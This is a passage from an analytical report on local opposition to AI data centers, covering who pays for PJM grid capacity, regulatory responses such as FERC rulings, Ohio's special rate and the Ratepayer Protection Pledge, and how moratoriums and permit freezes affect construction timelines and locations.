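Maryland's consumer advocate, the Office of People's Counsel, told FERC that PJM's plan to buy power could expose customers to up to $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). If that total covers all 15 years, it averages about $37 million a year.

Who owes the money matters more than the amount. Under the original plan, Maryland's share would stay the same until 2043, even if developers canceled their data centers. The state could protect households by assigning the whole share to data centers, but only if enough of them open to pay it. However, the advocate's figure is a maximum, and doing nothing would also hurt customers, who already pay the highest price the cap allows and still face a shortage.

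#### Has PJM bought anything?

PJM had not held the procurement by early November 2026, and FERC does not appear to have ruled on a revised version since then. PJM had planned to take offers from September 30 to October 21. On September 29, FERC accepted the original plan but suspended it for five months and ordered further review of how costs would be divided. It also questioned the terms for utilities that leave PJM and the collateral that electricity suppliers would have to post, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice*.

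Suppliers would have had to post $1.5 million in collateral for each megawatt, or about $10 billion for the full target. That is more than a megawatt's top-ups over the entire 15 years, which come to about $1.3 million at the highest average price and the current cap.

FERC encouraged PJM to file a new plan instead of waiting for the review, and PJM postponed the purchase. *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (Howland, 2026) describes the FERC chair's reaction.

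Howland reported in November that the consultancy ICF thinks the revised plan reduces the risk to utilities. If lower forecasts shrink the purchase to 630 MW and costs fall in proportion, Maryland's maximum would drop from $562 million to about $52 million. The delay may have spared customers from 15-year contracts for several thousand unneeded megawatts, but it will look like a mistake if the data centers are built after all.

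### A separate auction for data centers

The market monitor would rather have data centers buy capacity in a separate auction. In the invented region, the original customers would buy 900 MW at $100 per MW, or $90,000 a day. The data center would buy the old coal plant's remaining 50 MW and 50 MW from the new gas plant, all at the gas plant's price of $250 per MW, or $25,000 a day.

The data center pays $25,000 a day in either auction. The separate auction saves the original customers the extra $135,000 they would have paid in the ordinary one, mostly to existing plants. A separate auction can therefore protect households without charging data centers more, and the owners of existing plants have the most to lose.

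Data centers could also get around a separate auction by buying from existing plants. The nuclear plant's owner gets $100 per megawatt-day from households and could get $250 from the data center, so it would want to switch. That would leave households short of capacity and raise their price. To prevent this, a separate auction needs a rule that either keeps existing plants in the households' auction or makes data centers buy only from new plants. Plant owners would oppose either rule.

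Developers would also think harder about proposing a data center they might not build if they had to bid for capacity and post money to back the bid, whereas an ordinary forecast costs them nothing.

The legal obstacle is probably the same one that stopped the interim service. Data centers could argue that PJM was discriminating against them by charging a different price for the same product. PJM would have to show that new data centers differ from other customers in a way that justifies the different price. PJM could point to their size and rapid growth, but FERC was not persuaded in October.

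FERC had already turned down another of the monitor's ideas, having PJM make large customers wait in a queue until the region had enough capacity to serve them. The monitor had filed a complaint to establish that PJM could do this. On March 23, 2026, FERC found that the monitor hadn't shown that PJM was breaking any rule by connecting these customers, according to RTO Insider. The New York State Reliability Council (NYSRC, 2026) highlighted FERC's statement that its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" in the complaint.

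The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, wants PJM to remove data centers from the regular auction unless they bring new supply. This would protect households in much the same way, without a second auction.

### Special rates for large customers

States have clear authority over what utilities charge for delivering power, and Ohio has used it. In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio approved a special rate for new data centers above 25 MW served by AEP Ohio, the main utility in the Columbus area. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they said they would need, even if they use less. The requirement lasts up to 12 years, including four years to build up to full demand. The developer must also show that it can afford the project, and must pay an exit fee if it cancels.

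A developer that signs up for 200 MW but uses only 80 MW would still pay delivery charges on 170 MW. Without the special rate, AEP Ohio might build lines and substations for 200 MW and have to recover much of the cost from its other customers.

AEP Ohio stopped taking on new data centers in 2023 because it couldn't serve all the requests. After the special rate took effect, requests fell from about 30,000 MW to about 13,000 MW. The 17,000 MW that disappeared may not all have been speculative, since some developers may have moved their projects to another utility or decided to generate their own power. But a developer with a customer and financing has little reason to withdraw a request because of a rule that only makes it pay for the power it ordered.

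Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the terms during the case. The industry objected that the rate singled out data centers, even though other large customers can also ask for more power than they use. This objection is fair, and applying the rate to every customer above a certain size would address it.

The special rate covers the cost of AEP Ohio's wires. Ohio households still pay PJM's capacity price, and AEP Ohio has no control over the Virginia data centers that help raise it. The rate does help indirectly, because a utility with fewer speculative requests can give PJM a lower demand forecast.

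Some utilities go further and keep the power plants separate too. Troutman Energy Report notes that in November 2026, FERC let a sister company of the Indiana utility NIPSCO supply large customers, to protect the utility's existing ones. NIPSCO is outside PJM, but the same approach could work in PJM states where utilities own power plants.

#### Data centers beside power plants

A data center can also connect directly to a power plant next door and take little or nothing from the grid. Other customers worry that it will avoid paying for a grid it still relies on. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new transmission services for this arrangement. FERC commissioner David Rosner explained that, under the order, a data center that never draws energy from the grid still pays for the services that keep the grid stable, and one with full rights to grid power pays the full cost of transmission.

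The question of who pays for wider grid upgrades is still unsettled. Consumer advocates from five states complained in July 2026 that FERC's latest order on large customers had failed to address it (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026. They promised to build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and to pay for the grid upgrades they need, whether or not they use the power. They also agreed to offer their backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

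On paper, this is the most complete of the plans because it covers power plants as well as wires and puts the risk of a canceled project on the company. But it is voluntary and sets no penalty, and a household whose bill goes up can't use it to get money back.

Many developers also never signed, including QTS and Compass, which planned the Digital Gateway in Virginia. Developers like these lease their data centers to other companies, and a tenant that signed could dispute which costs are its own.

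The pledge is more useful when a regulator or utility writes its terms into a rate or contract. Chilsen reports that PJM tried this in August, when it pointed out that companies bound by the pledge would have to waive payment for cutting their power use. FERC rejected the interim service two months later, so nobody has tested whether the companies would waive the payment.

### Do these protections make residents more willing to accept a data center?

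No one seems to have tested whether residents would accept a project if they were told about a specific protection. Indirect evidence suggests the effect would be small. In the Harvard survey, people's views on electricity prices mattered much less to their support than their views on quality of life. A promise that bills won't rise is also weaker than a promise that they will fall, and it only helps if residents believe it.

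Ohio is the closest thing to a real test of whether such rates reduce opposition. AEP Ohio's rate, one of the stricter ones in the country, had been in force for more than a year when Ohioans voted on 21 local data center measures in November 2026. They voted against data centers on all 21. Grove City, in the Columbus area, was among the places that voted for limits. The rate didn't end local opposition, but the votes don't prove that such rates have no effect on opinion, since most voters had probably never heard of this one and opposition might have been stronger without it.

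Voters approved the Ohio measure that required financial guarantees from developers. They evidently wanted some protection against paying for a failed project, but the vote doesn't show whether they would welcome a developer that provided those guarantees.

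## What does the opposition change about where and how fast AI data centers are built?

Local opposition has had little effect so far on how fast the United States builds AI data centers. It has ended many early-stage projects and delayed a few large ones, but most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. The effect could be much larger in 2028, mainly because Texas has stopped issuing some permits. There is less evidence on how many projects have moved, because no tracker records where developers go after a town turns them down.

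### How much companies are building

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centers in 2026, Levy reported in August. That is more than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, going by a similar comparison in the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). (The IEA, or International Energy Agency, is an intergovernmental body that studies energy.)

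At the end of October, developers had 181 data centers under construction in the continental United States and another 539 planned, as Davis and Olson reported in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on chips and data centers, tracks construction with satellite images and local filings. In *Datacenters 2027* (2026), its analysts Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel expect the world to add more than 50 gigawatts (50,000 MW) of data center capacity in 2027, about as much as the industry had built in total through 2024. Forty campuses at an advanced stage of construction account for more than 24 GW of that. Tenants have also signed nearly $1 trillion in non-cancelable leases this year.

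SemiAnalysis expects about 38 GW of the 2027 total to be in the United States. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that roughly three-quarters of the 33.8 GW due in the 20 busiest states is already under construction.

SemiAnalysis expects the world to add more than 110 GW in 2027 and 2028, not counting what other countries build in 2028, but other forecasts are much lower. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that the world would add only about 25 GW in 2027. The IEA's November outlook has data centers using roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice what they use now, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). An extra 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average draw of 57 GW, so the world would add about 80 GW by 2030 if new data centers draw 70% of their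 full capacity on average.

These forecasts can both be right only if many of the new buildings are half idle. SemiAnalysis's figure for 2027 is easier to trust than its figure for 2028, because satellites can photograph buildings that are due to open in a year, while most of the projects behind the 2028 figure haven't been started.

### Why $130 billion is not a fifth of the buildout

Data Center Watch counted about $130 billion in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. That total is what many developers planned to spend over the life of their projects, so dividing it by the $700 billion that five companies expected to spend in one year would not give the share of the year's construction that opponents stopped. Much of the $130 billion is also only delayed.

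It also wouldn't be fair to spread the $130 billion over five years ($26 billion a year, or about 4% of the companies' spending), because opponents disrupt a new batch of projects every quarter. A better comparison would be with the planned cost of every project seeking approval in the same quarter, but no one seems to have published that total.

The $130 billion is hard to convert to gigawatts because reported costs per gigawatt vary widely. One of the largest AI data centers, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion, according to the research group Epoch AI. At that price, $130 billion would pay for about 4 GW. The Digital Gateway in Virginia, at $24.7 billion for 3 to 6 GW, comes to about $4 billion to $8 billion per gigawatt, so $130 billion would pay for 16 to 32 GW. The costs probably differ so much because some developers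 announce only the cost of land and buildings, while others include the computers, which cost far more.

### How many serious projects are late?

Sightline Climate, an energy data firm, estimated in February 2026 that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centers due that year would open late or not at all, as Hiar reported in *Data center construction delays grow* (2026). As much as 11 GW of the planned 16 GW showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Sightline blamed power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, so its estimate doesn't isolate the effect of opposition. Delays were also common before opposition surged. Latitude Media reported that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed.

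*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, disputes Sightline's estimate. Sightline found about 5 GW under construction, but SemiAnalysis's satellite images showed more than that at just two companies' sites. Many of the missing projects were never likely to open in 2026. For instance, one developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. In the six months to June, SemiAnalysis changed its 2026 forecast by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they lease.

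Serious data center projects do run late, often for reasons unrelated to local opposition. In New Jersey, a developer building for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 MW in four months. It took 10 or 11 months because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took longer than putting up the building.

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how much delay local moratoriums cause.

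| SemiAnalysis estimate, autumn 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| New US capacity expected in 2027 | 38 |
| New US capacity expected in 2028 | 62 |
| Planned capacity in places with a local moratorium | about 21 |
| Part of that capacity likely to be late | about 2.3 |
| Capacity delayed by New York's statewide order | nearly 1 |
| Texas's share of the 2028 capacity | nearly 19 |

The 2.3 GW is in three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Most of the other projects were legally protected from the new rules or would not need the affected permit until after the moratorium expired. Many moratoriums also cover places where nobody was about to build. Four Indiana counties that adopted one had no data centers, and Maine, whose legislature nearly imposed a statewide pause, had less than 5 MW planned.

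SemiAnalysis's customers include investors with large stakes in the buildout, but the bigger problem is that its forecast includes only likely projects, so its estimate misses the unlikely ones that opponents block. Some of those might have become likely with a few more years of work. Data Center Watch has the opposite problem, since it counts projects that would have failed anyway. The true effect is probably between the two estimates.

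### Why 2028 is less certain

Texas has the largest share of the data center capacity due in 2028, and opposition could slow construction most there. Governor Greg Abbott ordered a grid audit in August, and on September 21 the state's environmental agency stopped issuing permits for data centers. For some developers, the permit freeze matters more than the audit because it also covers the on-site power plants that would have let them operate without a grid connection.

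Before the election, Barkin and colleagues called a long freeze in Texas the biggest risk to their forecast. The state's grid operator aims to file its audit on December 10, after which Abbott could reopen permitting. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated him, promised a moratorium until the legislature passed protections for communities and household bills. The legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, so the freeze could last from eight months to about a year unless Abbott reopens permitting before he leaves office or the two parties reach an early deal.

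As a rough estimate, if the freeze delayed every Texas project due in 2028 by eight months, and those projects would otherwise have opened evenly through the year, about 12 GW would slip into 2029, a fifth of the new US capacity expected in 2028. A full year's delay would push back nearly 19 GW, or 30%. Both figures are too high as forecasts because some projects already have their permits, but delays in other states could add to the total. In October, Oregon extended its own freeze to air and water permits, until July 2027.

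The bank UBS estimates that about 30% of the US data center capacity due in 2028 is at risk of a pause (Sean, 2026, *SOX plunges 12.2% as midterm backlash hits AI chip demand timing*). Two days after the election, an index of chip companies' shares fell 12.2%, its worst day since March 2020, and Meta's president said new data centers would be harder to build. Investors evidently took the election results seriously, though one day's share prices are a poor guide to how much will be built.

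### Power equipment, chips and other limits

Opposition is one of several things slowing data center construction. The IEA lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging (joining processors and memory into a single unit) as bottlenecks that take years to clear. Because of these bottlenecks, its forecast for growth in data centers' electricity use by 2030 is about the same as the one it made in 2025, even though companies are spending much more.

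Despite shortages, AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

The tightest of these limits determines how fast computing capacity grows, so their effects don't simply add up. Suppose chipmakers can supply enough chips in a year to fill 40 GW of data centers, and developers have 50 GW of buildings ready. If opponents block 5 GW, companies can still install every chip in the remaining 45 GW. If opponents block 15 GW, only 35 GW remain, and companies can't install 5 GW worth of chips. Opposition can therefore grow for a while without affecting computing capacity, and then have a large effect.

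Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processors may become the main limit in 2027 and 2028. If so, the country can lose quite a few sites before AI companies have less computing power. Local opposition is also easier to avoid than a shortage of parts. A developer that can't get permission in one county can try another, but the wait for a transformer is about as long in Georgia as in Ohio.

Opposition can make some of the other limits worse, though. A new transmission line needs approval from many places, and people who dislike data centers can object to it. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes a growing backlog of projects that is straining planning and regulatory systems and holding up grid connections and other approvals. It is often hard to say how much of a project's delay is due to opponents.

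### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter is a $165 billion data center campus near the Mexican border. Opponents and regulators have delayed it by about two years, but its location has not changed. Knuhtsen and colleagues reconstruct most of the project's history from public filings.

The campus was supposed to run on two on-site gas plants instead of the grid. In November 2025, the developers applied for air permits that would let each plant emit just under 250 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. A plant that can emit 250 tons or more needs a much stricter permit. New Mexico's environment department calculated that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

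The department received about 7,155 comments on the applications. In March 2026, it ordered a public hearing and postponed its decision from April to July. Oracle withdrew the applications in April and proposed fuel cells instead. Fuel cells generate electricity from gas without burning it, and these would emit only about 37 tons a year in total.

Fuel cells still need gas, and there was no pipeline to deliver it. The planned pipeline would carry enough gas to run about 2 GW of ordinary gas plants. In March, the State Land Office refused to let it cross state land. Federal regulators then objected that the project lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office, and environmental groups joined the case. In May, FERC began a full review of other routes. The pipeline company swore that no alternative was workable.

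In June, Oracle still told investors that it would hand over the campus in the first half of 2027, but SemiAnalysis expects the campus to get its first power in 2029. Davis and Olson reported that by September, Oracle was taking steps to protect itself from the cost of the delay. Farmers and environmental groups are also fighting over the project's water. Levy reported that one group has challenged the state's approval of the project's wells.

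Opponents did not cause all of this. The gas plants' projected emissions exceeded the limit before anyone held a hearing, and the pipeline company had allowed less than a year to get a pipeline approved and built. But the hearing and the objections added months of delay to a schedule that had no room for them. SemiAnalysis concludes that opposition rarely kills a well-funded project of this size, though it can delay one past its contract deadlines.

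Oracle has not moved the campus, probably because starting again would take even longer. It can take more than four years to get from buying land to opening a data center. The developer Tract had much less to lose when it withdrew its Arizona project and announced a similar one nearby. Developers can move early-stage projects fairly easily, but they tend to keep advanced ones in place and wait.

### On-site power

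A data center with its own power plant can spare other customers the cost of serving it. In the hypothetical region described earlier, the capacity price would have stayed at $100 if the data center had generated all of its own power.

Developers build their own power plants mostly because grid connections are slow. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants could come to supply data centers worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

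On-site gas doesn't fully protect household bills either. A data center that relies on the grid when its own plant breaks down still needs backup capacity there. It also burns gas during the same cold snaps as other users, and high gas prices were a major reason PJM's power was so expensive in January 2026. Orders for gas turbines for data centers rose 70% in 2025, so utilities and other plant developers are waiting longer for theirs.

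Meanwhile, the neighbors live near a power plant as well as a data center. One of Project Jupiter's two plants would have had 34 gas turbines based on jet engines. People near such a site are exposed to noise and nitrogen oxides, while households across the whole grid share the savings on capacity. This could easily increase local opposition, since people who object to data centers care more about quality of life and the environment than about electricity prices. Fuel cells are cleaner and quieter than turbines, but they need the same gas.

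States can also block on-site power plants. Texas's permit freeze covers them, and Michigan, Oregon and Minnesota have passed laws to protect their requirement that utilities use only emissions-free power by 2040.

### Where developers go instead

Levy reported that developers are looking deeper into rural America, mainly because they need huge tracts of land. They still face opposition there. The trade publication Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* expects developers to favor communities that want data centers. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, written for Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, argues that investment moves elsewhere when a community rejects a data center.

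Companies are spending more than ever on data centers despite the cancellations, which is some evidence that opposition moves projects elsewhere rather than stopping them. But total spending doesn't show whether any particular project moved. A company that loses a site in Virginia and opens one in Texas may have planned both from the start.

Texas is a likely destination for projects leaving PJM. It has its own grid, so a data center that moved there would no longer affect PJM's prices. SemiAnalysis projects that Texas will have nearly 30% of new US capacity in 2028. However, developers also like Texas for its land and gas, and until recently for its quick approvals, so opposition in PJM may not explain this growth. Northern Virginia, which is in PJM, still has one of the country's densest clusters of planned and unfinished data centers, so developers have not abandoned the region.

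There is even less sign that construction is moving abroad. SemiAnalysis forecasts that about three-quarters of the world's new capacity for 2027 will be in the United States. Other countries have limits too. Denmark, for example, has paused all new grid connections for data centers, The Next Web reported.

Developers find it harder to move projects as more places refuse them. Local governments adopted 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025. The country has about 3,100 counties and many more cities and towns, so 300 moratoriums leave plenty of land. But a large data center also needs a strong grid connection or a gas pipeline, and far fewer places have one. A moratorium in a county with no proposal doesn't delay anything today, but it removes a place where a developer could have gone next.

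### What companies now offer

Amazon's cloud division and Google have started to drop their non-disclosure agreements with local officials, according to Barkin and colleagues. This concession is easy for the companies to make and probably useful, given how much residents resent the secrecy.

Several large companies had already promised at the White House to pay for the power and grid upgrades they need. Some developers now also offer credits on household electricity bills. In Australia, AirTrunk offered a package worth A$37 million, or 1% of the project's cost, to the community around a A$3.7 billion data center. At the same rate, a $5 billion project in an American town of 25,000 people would provide $2,000 per resident. That is a fifth of the $10,000 that the typical non-supporter wanted in the National Security Institute's survey, though people might accept less in a real offer than they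 asked for in a hypothetical one.

Developers can partly address concerns about water through design, because a closed cooling system reuses its water instead of evaporating it. Many can also meet a demand for a detailed water study. But towns have rejected plans that included closed cooling systems and noise limits, according to Iceotope, a cooling company that would benefit if better cooling persuaded them.

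States have done more than companies on taxes. Some governors have halted sales tax exemptions for new data centers, and Abbott promised to end a Texas tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. Barkin and colleagues worry much more about pauses than about conditions like these, because a developer can pay for a grid upgrade or change its cooling and keep building, but it can't build without a permit that the state has stopped issuing.

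#### Building trades unions

Construction workers are the industry's most useful allies. Building trades union members work on a great many large data center projects, and national union leaders say membership is growing faster than they have ever seen, Levy reported. Technology companies are spending millions of dollars on training programs, and unions lobby for data centers in Congress, in state legislatures, and at town meetings.

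The unions may matter more after the 2026 elections, because many of the new officials who want to restrict data centers are Democrats who also want union support, which gives them a reason to prefer conditions over bans. Union members also have a more local stake than the developer, because local electricians lose the work if a project moves to another state, while the developer still gets its data center.

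### Will the opposition slow AI or just move it?

The argument that public opposition will slow AI rests on its spread from counties to states. A developer can build in another county, but when a state as large as Texas stops issuing permits, many projects have to wait at once. Nine of the 20 major-party candidates for governor in ten key states wanted a pause on new construction, and the other 11 wanted conditions. The nine were split about evenly between the parties. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) warned in August that election losses for data centers' supporters could lead to more pauses. It also pointed out that technology companies have invested on the assumption that AI use will grow quickly. If delays reduce their returns, they may find it harder to pay for the next round of construction, including in places that welcome it.

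Data centers also take years to develop, so much of the damage from local opposition wouldn't be visible yet. If it takes four years to get from buying land to opening a data center, a site that a county rejected in 2026 might not have opened until 2030. The current construction boom is therefore weak evidence about how much the opposition will reduce later construction.

The opposite argument is that developers have far more sites than they can use. Requests to connect large customers to US grids exceed 1,000 GW, about 16 times the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2028. In Texas, requests reached 410 GW in April, nearly five times the state's record demand. Most of these projects are speculative, so opponents can stop hundreds without affecting one that would have opened. Companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend can also afford to prepare several sites for each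 data center they need.

The figures for 2026 and 2027 support the second argument, except that many of the stopped projects were probably never going to open, so they didn't move elsewhere. The first argument is stronger for 2028, but even a bad year might delay AI companies less than it seems, because computing power is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 2.6 times a year.

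Suppose capacity would otherwise grow that fast in 2028, from 100 units to 260. If three-quarters of the 160 new units were due in the United States and 30% of those were delayed into 2029, the world would end 2028 with about 224 units. At the same growth rate, it would reach 260 about two months late. The delay would be shorter if companies installed some of the idle chips elsewhere, and longer if other large states followed Texas or the freeze lasted into 2028.

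Newer chips also make each building more productive. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the same year. A company that can't get a new building can replace the old chips in an existing one, if it can get newer chips.

A shortage of data center space would probably affect the leading AI developers last. Other companies use much of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI tripled its data center capacity in both 2024 and 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic could outbid most other users for the remaining space, so smaller AI companies and their customers would pay higher prices well before work on the most advanced models slowed.
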